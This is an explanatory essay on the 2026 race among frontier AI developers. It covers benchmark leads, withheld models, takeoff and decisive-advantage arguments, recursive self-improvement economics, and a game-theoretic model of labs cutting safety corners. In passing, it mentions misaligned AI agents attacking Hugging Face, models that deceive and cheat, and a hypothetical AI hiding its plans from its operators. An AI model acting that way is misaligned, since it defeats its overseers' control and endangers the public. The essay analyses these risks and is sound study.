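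Second Thoughts had reached a similar view in the spring. Only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model requires, and it said that Meta, xAI and Google were not getting results for their money. It described the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as too close to call, and said everyone else would probably find it very hard to catch up.

Computing power alone does not explain this division. According to Second Thoughts, Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, yet fewer than one percent of respondents in an informal survey preferred its Gemini model for coding. The audience may have leaned towards Anthropic, but that would not explain Google's result. xAI had built two huge data centres in record time, and was handing one to Anthropic because it could not use it. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that xAI trained Grok 4 with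 more than seven times the computation used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored three points lower.

The two leaders were also short of chips. Anthropic suffered frequent outages and tightened its usage limits, while OpenAI had by one estimate contracted for twice as much future data-centre capacity as Anthropic. Second Thoughts attributes their position to an old commercial pattern in which early success brings investment, customers and talented staff, which in turn bring more success. Much of Anthropic's fast-growing revenue came from coding agents, which carry out software projects with little supervision. Such a lead can last for years without any AI improving itself, and it can end when a rich competitor becomes well organised.

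Google seems to have caught up in the autumn. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, about six weeks after Sacks's post. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* said that Google "may have finally caught up" with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had led for most of the year. On the Intelligence Index, a separate ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Carbon scored 59. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported. Meta's best model followed at 50.

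Google's brief lead ended in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Its margin was bigger than Google's had been, but OpenAI and Google both released new models within nine days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November.

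The same three companies had also been close together in January, when The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported a three-way tie among them. The number of companies at the front thus went from three to two and back to three within a year. It was fair to call the field a duopoly in September but doubtful by November, and five was never a good count.

### What a ranking can hide

Artificial Analysis found that tie using a new version of its index, which replaced three older tests with harder ones. The best scores fell from 73 to 50 although no model had changed. A one-point lead therefore means something different on each version, and converting either lead into weeks requires a measured rate of progress.

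Epoch's index is built to avoid this problem, but its scores still change when Epoch adds tests. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in data from the late spring and 152.6 in the September data. Epoch had added many benchmarks in the meantime, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven that feed into the index. The 2.5-point drop was larger than the gap between Astra and Anthropic's best model in September.

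Scores also depend on how a test is set up. A model usually scores higher if it is allowed to think for longer, and testers do not always give rivals the same allowance. In the October ranking, Carbon ran at its "high" setting, while Opus 5.5 and Astra ran at "max". Costs also differ greatly. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $12.99 per task, and Carbon cost not much more than half of that. If two models tie but one costs twice as much to run, a customer may reasonably prefer the cheaper one, while a government worried about dangerous abilities may care only about what the more expensive one can do.

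A single number also averages over different strengths. Carbon was first overall, but it was behind Opus 5.5 at programming when Opus ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and behind models from xAI, Meta and Moonshot on knowledge work. This agrees with Sacks's observation that models specialise. It also means that a company could be level with its rivals on average but well ahead in the skill that matters most, which might be AI research.

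One developer may already have pulled ahead without benchmarks showing it. Second Thoughts describes a near-consensus among insiders that Anthropic had done so in late 2025 and early 2026, mainly because of its coding agents. Yet Anthropic did not set a single record between September 2024 and June 2026 on Epoch's index, which consists of benchmark scores. Google DeepMind's own engineers were judging by a year of daily work, and some reportedly threatened to leave if they lost access to Claude. It is still possible that the insiders were following fashion.

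### Models the public cannot use

Rankings can include only the models that testers are allowed to use and report on. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding security flaws and had broken records on software-development benchmarks. Anthropic's own engineers could use it for everything, but outside access was restricted to cybersecurity work at about 50 companies. According to Mowshowitz, the White House effectively vetoed a plan to extend access to about 120 companies, partly because officials feared that the government would not get enough use of the model.

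That April, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had caught up for the first time in months, comparing GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's top public model. The two companies' public models were close, with OpenAI slightly ahead on Epoch's index, but the gap between their internal models may have been quite different.

Nobody outside Anthropic could say how different Mythos Preview was from other leading models. It is missing from Epoch's September scores, although Epoch tested it before release. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, but according to notes on the model published as *Epoch AI*, that version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and few tests link its scores to the public ones. The two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable.

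Public scores can make the gap between two companies look smaller or larger than it is, because either may have a better model it hasn't released. If two companies are level in public but one has an unreleased model that is three months further along, the real gap is about 3.5 points, almost twice the September gap between Astra and Anthropic's best model. In the spring, some speculated that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-5.5 with little polish and could soon follow it with something better.

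Governments can also widen the gap between the models that exist and the models people can use. In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company then released it in stages. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that a similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, the highest-scoring model on Epoch's index at the time. Sacks protested that restricting the best American models departed from the strategy meant to win the race.

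By November all three leading companies were limiting access to at least one model. Google gave Carbon to cyber defenders first, and OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Cyber for approved security customers. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to verified organisations. This restriction is milder than the one in the spring because the public can use the same underlying model for all but some purposes. A return to the spring's arrangement would matter more for the followers. If Chinese developers do learn from the output of American models, they could not learn from a model they cannot query, and their lag could grow without appearing in any public score.

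## Whether a close race would stay close if AI speeds up AI research

Sacks was right that rivals could not keep overtaking a company whose AI had already run away from them. First place on Epoch's index passed from one company to another nine times, which is therefore good evidence that no runaway had begun by the summer of 2026. These changes are much weaker evidence about later years, because people still directed the research behind the models that took first place.

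Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a sense of how much reassurance is justified. Take someone who thinks it as likely as not that one developer will eventually run away from the rest. Say they would expect the leading models to be this close today with probability 0.6 if a runaway lies ahead, and 0.9 if none does. With these invented numbers, the revised probability of a runaway is

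*(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4*

so the belief falls from 50 percent to 40.

The result depends almost entirely on the 0.6. Someone who thinks a future winner would already be well ahead might choose 0.2, which would lower their belief to 18 percent. Someone who expects the gap to open only after AIs take over the research would choose 0.9 for both cases and learn nothing from the rankings. Sacks and his opponents can therefore agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about what the scores predict.

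All nine changes of lead happened while people were doing most of the research, so they are closer to one observation than to nine as evidence about what happens once people no longer do most of it. Counting each change as a separate update of the same size would cut the 50 percent too far, to less than 3 percent.

Fast progress is an unreliable sign too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, that compares how strongly AI feeds back into AI research with how fast further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of each small improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. A developer could cross that line before anybody noticed an acceleration, and progress could also be rapid below it, for example because investors were paying for more chips.

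When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the speed of takeoff online, Yudkowsky made a similar point about nuclear reactors. Two reactors could look almost identical when switched on but diverge over many generations of neutrons. A thousand neutrons die out within 10,000 generations if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grow to about 22 million if each is 1.001 times the size.

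### A three-month lead at different speeds

How much a lead matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. If ability doubles every *d* months and a rival follows the same path *m* months behind, the leader is 2^(*m*/*d*) times as capable as the rival. "Ability" here must be a quantity that can double, such as the amount of research a company's AIs can do in a day.

| Time for ability to double | Leader's ability compared with a rival three months behind |
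|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

A rival could make up for the first of these gaps by buying more chips. In the last case, the rival's AIs would need 22 years to do what the leader's AIs do in a day. In both cases, the leader would be three months ahead in calendar time.

Few forecasts have ability doubling every week. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, built an earlier model of takeoff for Open Philanthropy. His best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as AI able to do 20 percent of them. In the model's median run, the effective compute of the largest training run grows by that much in three years. It doubles every 2.7 months on average, so a three-month lead would mean slightly more than twice as much effective compute.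 The gap would be wider towards the end if growth was accelerating.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. It adds that Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after those three years. A company can therefore pull away from its rivals without any sudden jump.

But the gap opens as it does in the table only if doubling times fall and the lead stays three months long. The second condition turned out to be the weak point in the best-known argument that a slow takeoff could produce a single winner.

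### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Christiano had predicted something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this premise but still put the chance that one project would become able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

He argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required shrinks to between about four months and three years, which technology companies quite often have.

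No country managed to stay 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its inventions at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would be better at keeping its secrets, because it has far fewer people to watch than a whole economy and needs to keep them for only a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb. Kokotajlo imagined the leading AI companies "going quiet", using everyone else's published research while keeping their own discoveries secret.

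In his scenario, a one-year lead narrows to six months during the takeoff. He wrote that those six months would be worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own multiplier gives 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he considered sufficient.

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious problem. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds ten a month, the lead is three months. If everyone starts to find ideas ten times as fast, the same 30 ideas give a lead of nine days. To stay three months ahead, the leader would now need 300 such ideas.

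Whether followers can narrow the lead depends on how much of the progress is secret. If every company shares nothing, the leader stays the same number of months ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car always passes each point three seconds after the first. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

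As an example of the second case, suppose both companies receive 90 public ideas a month after the speed-up, while the leader finds ten more in secret and the rival finds eight. After a year, the leader's advantage has grown from 30 ideas to 54. But the rival now acquires 98 ideas a month, so it is only about two and a half weeks behind. If the doubling time has also fallen tenfold, from four months to 12 days, the leader is about 2.6 times as capable as the rival. If both companies had kept everything secret and stayed three months apart, the leader would be about 180 times as capable.

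Kokotajlo concluded that the more parties contribute to the takeoff, the stronger the automatic force against a single winner. But he still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. By then Christiano had agreed that a major power, though not a company, might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight the American government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and persuasion.

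### Christiano's case for close rivals

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano said he expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He therefore thought AI would change the world a great deal before anyone built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in their debate.

His reason is economic. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half as much and train an AI that would merely transform the world, because it would earn enormous profits in those six months. Similarly, a state that could get a large military advantage from a cheaper, weaker AI would not wait for the best one. Whoever first built an AI that could take over the world would therefore face rich,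 heavily armed rivals with AIs almost as good.

Yudkowsky answered that a technology almost as good as another may still be useless. An AI that can hide 95 percent of its plans from its operators has reason to wait, while a slightly more capable one that can hide all of them has reason to act. He also gave examples from ordinary technology. Before Bitcoin, for instance, no cryptocurrency had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano replied that big surprises happen where few people have spent much money. He expected a company that built very powerful AI to be competing with an industry that had already invested trillions.

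So far, events have mostly matched Christiano's predictions. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", with large effects on the speed of programming well before any takeover, while Yudkowsky doubted that there would be trillions of dollars of investment beforehand. The coding assistants arrived in roughly the order Christiano described, and several companies have spent enormous sums on them. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens after a threshold that nobody has yet crossed, so gradual progress towards that threshold does not refute it.

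The takeoff Christiano described wouldn't be slow by most people's standards either. He suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings together would fit within a year. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused for some unrelated reason to use AI in AI research and then changed their minds. A long restriction on such use could therefore lead to a sudden takeoff once lifted, if AI had kept improving in the meantime.

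### How followers keep up

Both sides of this dispute need to know how quickly a leader's discoveries reach its rivals. Discoveries now spread in several ways, and faster research would affect some of these ways more than others.

Competitors can train on the output of the leader's best model only while the leader sells access to it. A company that uses its best model to design the next one could decide not to sell access.

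Employees also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. An engineer who spends two months moving to a competitor arrives with two-month-old ideas, which isn't a great handicap if AI ability doubles every four months. If it doubles every week, the ideas are more than eight doublings old. And if AIs design and run most of the experiments, the engineer may not have understood the most recent ones.

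Theft is different, because copying a file takes no longer when research speeds up. Kokotajlo originally argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times more frequent, since they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. That sounds right, but each theft could be worth much more. If a spy copied the trained parameters of an AI system that does research, a rival with enough computers could immediately run many copies of it to make further discoveries.

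Shared suppliers also help followers. The leading AI companies buy chips and data-centre capacity from overlapping groups of firms, which benefit from having several customers. A leader that designed a better chip would still need another company to manufacture it.

Selling its best model earns a company money but makes the model easier to copy, so a company that keeps the model to itself gives up revenue. Kokotajlo expected investors to cover that lost revenue for about five years, as Google covered DeepMind's losses when they were something like a billion dollars a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. This supports Kokotajlo's expectation, although the investors have been backing companies that release their models and show that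 customers want them.

### When growth feeds itself

Whether doubling times will fall at all depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, begin with a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Let *L* be research effort. Then

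*dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)*

The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually less than 1, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's discoveries. The exponent *β* measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

When people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now let AIs do all of it on a fixed number of computers. If software that is twice as efficient lets those computers do twice as much research, *L* is proportional to *A*, and the equation gives

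*growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)*

If *λ* is greater than *β*, growth speeds up by itself. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the equation produces infinitely many doublings in less than four years, though in practice some physical limit would prevent this. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, so progress gradually slows even though machines do all the work. In this model, machines that can design better machines cause an intelligence explosion only if *λ* is greater than *β*, whereas I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow.

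The same comparison determines what happens to two developers on the same path a few months apart, if neither copies the other. If growth accelerates, the ratio of their abilities keeps rising. If growth fades, the ratio falls towards 1, and the follower ends up almost level with the leader while staying the same number of months behind.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *λ/β* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the leading companies' staff and the computing power they use for experiments. The ratio is therefore about 1, which is the boundary between acceleration and fading.

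An estimate this close to the boundary doesn't settle much, because its inputs are uncertain. The researchers list estimates of annual efficiency growth that include 2.5-fold for the first stage of training at the largest scale and tenfold for the whole process. If research effort triples in both cases, the ratio is about 0.8 with the first estimate and about 2.1 with the second. The researchers also note that reliable figures for the computation used in training are scarce after 2024, which is when AI began to do a noticeable share of the work.

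### Fifteen percent a point

In the simple model, AIs already do all the research. To cover today's mix of people and AIs, Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in points on Epoch's index. From Epoch's data, they estimate that making software about 15 percent more efficient raises a model's score by one point. Since the return to research is about 1, that efficiency gain takes about 15 percent more research effort. Progress can therefore accelerate without more staff or chips only if each additional point makes the company's research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

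The real figure appears to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up programmers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 percent per point. To meet the condition over the same period, productivity would have needed to rise more than ninefold.

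Even 9 percent may be too high. The fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate, which the researchers think is very likely an overestimate, and it comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which implies 2 to 4 percent a point. Research also depends on more than staff. The researchers cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 3 percent a point.

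But the average doesn't show whether the gains are growing. If productivity stayed flat over the first eight points and quadrupled over the last eight, the recent gain would be 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. No published figures rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research was probably not accelerating by itself when they wrote in September 2026, but that the feedback was getting stronger. They also say their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

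### The limits of computing power

Slow experiments can hold back research even when the researchers get better. If an engineer writes code for ten days and then waits ten days for the results, an AI that codes a hundred times as fast shortens the cycle from 20 days to just over ten. Even faster coding could barely shorten it further. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its products. The rest went into experiments and other development work, which suggests that experiments are a large part of the job.

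No one knows how far clever researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who helped write the September paper, had tried to measure this the year before, but their results were inconclusive. If AIs choose experiments better than people do, the same chips will produce more discoveries. Anthropic has compared its models with its human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models released in 2025.

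Progress can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model has two stages that each take half the computation. If AI makes the second stage 50 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 51, so the whole process becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result quickly, such as in tuning a program to run faster, and less with new designs, which take much longer to test.

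Some better algorithms may work only at a larger scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements in software helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that remains true, an AI doing research with a fixed supply of chips could invent excellent methods that its company lacked the computing power to use.

For these reasons, a shortage of chips makes a runaway through software alone less likely, but it does not necessarily keep the race close. A company with a better model earns more and raises more money, which buys more chips for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues say that this economic feedback is clearly already under way. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a company can increase its own computing power faster than that only by taking a larger share. If local opposition keeps blocking new data centres, as it did with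 at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, the companies that secured their capacity early would have an advantage that rivals could not overcome by using leaked ideas.

Progress might also speed up only in certain skills. AIs could become very good at optimising software and proving theorems while improving slowly at work that is hard to check, such as negotiation or running a factory. A company with such AIs might be far ahead of its rivals in mathematics and AI research but unable to dominate anybody, at least until those skills helped it find methods that worked for other skills too.

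### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI companies use AI in their research much more than they used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Both figures measure activity rather than discoveries. When code becomes easier to write, companies produce more of it, including code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

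Tests of research skill give mixed results. According to the developers' own reports, recent models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but fail most of the time at complicated debugging. Cunningham and colleagues add that benchmark problems differ from those that arise in training a real frontier model.

Public scores show little acceleration so far. Epoch's record score rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which is close to its usual pace. At twice that pace, it would have risen by about 30. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast as in previous years. That may still be right, because the estimate covers only one company and the earlier years may include the slower period before reasoning models.

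If one company were moving at twice the pace of its rivals, its lead would grow by a year's worth of their progress every year. Naam wrote in the spring of 2026 that no AI company had yet shown it could turn a lead in capabilities, market share or usage into faster progress. The rest of the year mostly supports his claim, since OpenAI and Google had both caught up with Anthropic by November.

Naam's observation is evidence against a private feedback loop that is already strong, but weaker evidence against a loop that all the leaders share. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had AIs that doubled the pace of their research, they would stay level, and the rankings would look much as they do now. Companies with weaker AIs or fewer chips would fall further behind in ability. The wide gap between Astra and the best models from xAI and Meta fits this pattern, but it also fits the simpler explanation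 that xAI and Meta spent their money badly.

Forecasters have given higher odds that AI will automate AI research than that it will greatly speed it up. In a study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of prediction) an 8 percent chance, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. The nine months between the forecasts may explain part of the difference. But both could be right, because an AI might build its successor without help and still make progress no faster than people would have, if a shortage of chips or the difficulty of the research held it back.

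Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI speeds up AI research, even small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in power. Only the companies can say how near they are to such an acceleration. The researchers ask them to publish how their research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AIs, how quickly their software becomes more efficient, and what share of technical advances their AIs produce. A randomised trial inside a laboratory, with some teams using the new model and others the old one, would be better still. Whatever the public rankings showed, the company would have reached the threshold for an acceleration if the teams with a model one point better got 15 percent more research done.

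## Whether competition makes developers less careful

A company that thinks its research is about to accelerate can stop to check its models, or it can press on because a rival is seven weeks behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this choice. In the model, a race is most dangerous when it is close, so the closeness that reassured Sacks is the source of the risk.

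In one model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's level of safety affects the outcome, because its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

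Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards rivals. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

### Why the leader cuts corners

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is the better choice if

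*s − Δ > s(1 − e)*, which means *s > Δ/e*.

The leader can foresee this, so it lowers its safety to Δ/*e*, the level at which the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can remain completely safe.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.5, and *e* = 1. If the leader chose safety 0.5, it would score 0.3, and the follower could beat it by choosing safety 0.1 and scoring 0.4. The follower's AI would then have a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster, but the follower prefers a 10 percent chance of success to a payoff of zero. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, where even a follower that takes no precautions can only tie. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. With *e* = 0.5, the leader could choose safety 0.6, and the chance would be 40 percent.

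To get an average, let capabilities be random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, *n* such numbers divide the line into *n* + 1 stretches of equal length, so the expected gap between the best team and the second best is 1/(*n* + 1). With *e* = 1 the leader's safety equals the gap, and the expected risk of disaster is

*1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)*

The risk is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Adding teams raises the risk because the second best is then usually closer to the best, even though the extra teams are no more reckless than the first two.

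### What the teams know about each other

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. In the second case, all teams choose the same level of safety *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If capabilities range from 0 to *μ*, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival raises its expected payoff by *se*. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

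The number *μ* expresses how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At *μ* = 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much as the whole difference between the weakest possible team and the strongest. At *μ* = 4 it is worth a quarter of that difference. With *e* = 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 4 | Five teams, *μ* = 4 |
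|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is always lowest when no team knows anything about anyone's progress. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't work out how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. By this reasoning, a public league table of AI models does some harm. But they also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust needed for an agreement to slow down.

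Adding teams can lower the risk. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to about 0.5 percent with five.

Enmity between teams affects the risk about as much as the number of teams does. When every team has full information and *μ* = 1, halving *e* reduces the risk from 67 to 42 percent for two teams and from 83 to 67 percent for five. Five developers with half the enmity are therefore about as dangerous as two with full enmity. This is encouraging because trust between companies may be easier to change than the number of companies.

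### How far to trust the model

The percentages are not forecasts. They are high partly because the model assumes that an AI built with no precautions always causes a disaster. If such an AI caused one only 10 percent of the time, the same race with *e* = 1 would produce a risk of 6.7 percent for two teams and 8.3 percent for five. The risk would still depend on the number of teams, but far more on how dangerous an AI built with no precautions is.

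The model's assumption that there is a single prize is a bigger simplification. In the AI industry so far, companies that were second or third for a few months have kept their customers and raised more money. Sacks denies that the first powerful AI will take everything, so he can reject the model's starting assumption. If he is right, a company has much less reason to risk everything to finish first.

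But his opponents can reply that if a runaway is still possible, the developers' closeness gives each of them a reason to hurry when haste is most dangerous. Closeness is therefore reassuring only if the feared scenario was unlikely for some other reason. The companies' own beliefs also matter, because they will race for a prize they think exists even if it doesn't.

In the model, safety precautions also can only hurt a team's chance of winning. There are no customers who prefer reliable products, no courts, and no regulators. Everything happens at once, so nobody can learn from a small accident. All teams have the same enmity, and none of them thinks it would be a safer winner than the others. Armstrong and colleagues mention some of these refinements, including unequal enmity and a race that unfolds over time. Several of the omitted factors would make developers more careful than the model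 predicts, so it helps to look at what developers have done.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies allow them to take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework says the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

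Such clauses make some sense for misuse, since attackers can switch to the rival's less guarded model. That reason doesn't apply to loss of control, where a second careless developer adds to the danger. If one company's AI has a 10 percent chance of escaping and doing great damage, and a second company relaxes its safeguards until its AI is equally risky, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent.

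In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs before it develops more capable models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

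This is close to the rule that Armstrong and his co-authors derived thirteen years earlier, in which a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI partly over safety, so it was probably the company most likely to keep a burdensome promise regardless of its rivals. The change is the clearest evidence that competition weakens developers' commitments, although it doesn't yet show how Anthropic would act on the weaker promise.

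A comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives one argument for the change. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that things go well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if one of its rivals does. If it stopped alone, its rivals would take the lead and a bad outcome would become more likely. The commenter considers this a rational position for Anthropic. But every company that trusts itself more than its competitors can make the same calculation, and none of them would stop as a result.

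### Asking to be slowed down

The people who build frontier models began to complain publicly about this pressure in the summer of 2026. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asks the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

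The statement doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown, but some signatories did in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) listed the pressures against slowing down. About 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and both companies and officials feared that an American slowdown would let China take the lead.

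Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown how a swarm of misaligned AIs might behave. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

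He saw little point in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time could barely act on their own. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can use the time they gain to study real examples of this behavior.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, then developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and then governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it could take alone. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead, so he evidently expected a company that slowed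 down alone to sacrifice something.

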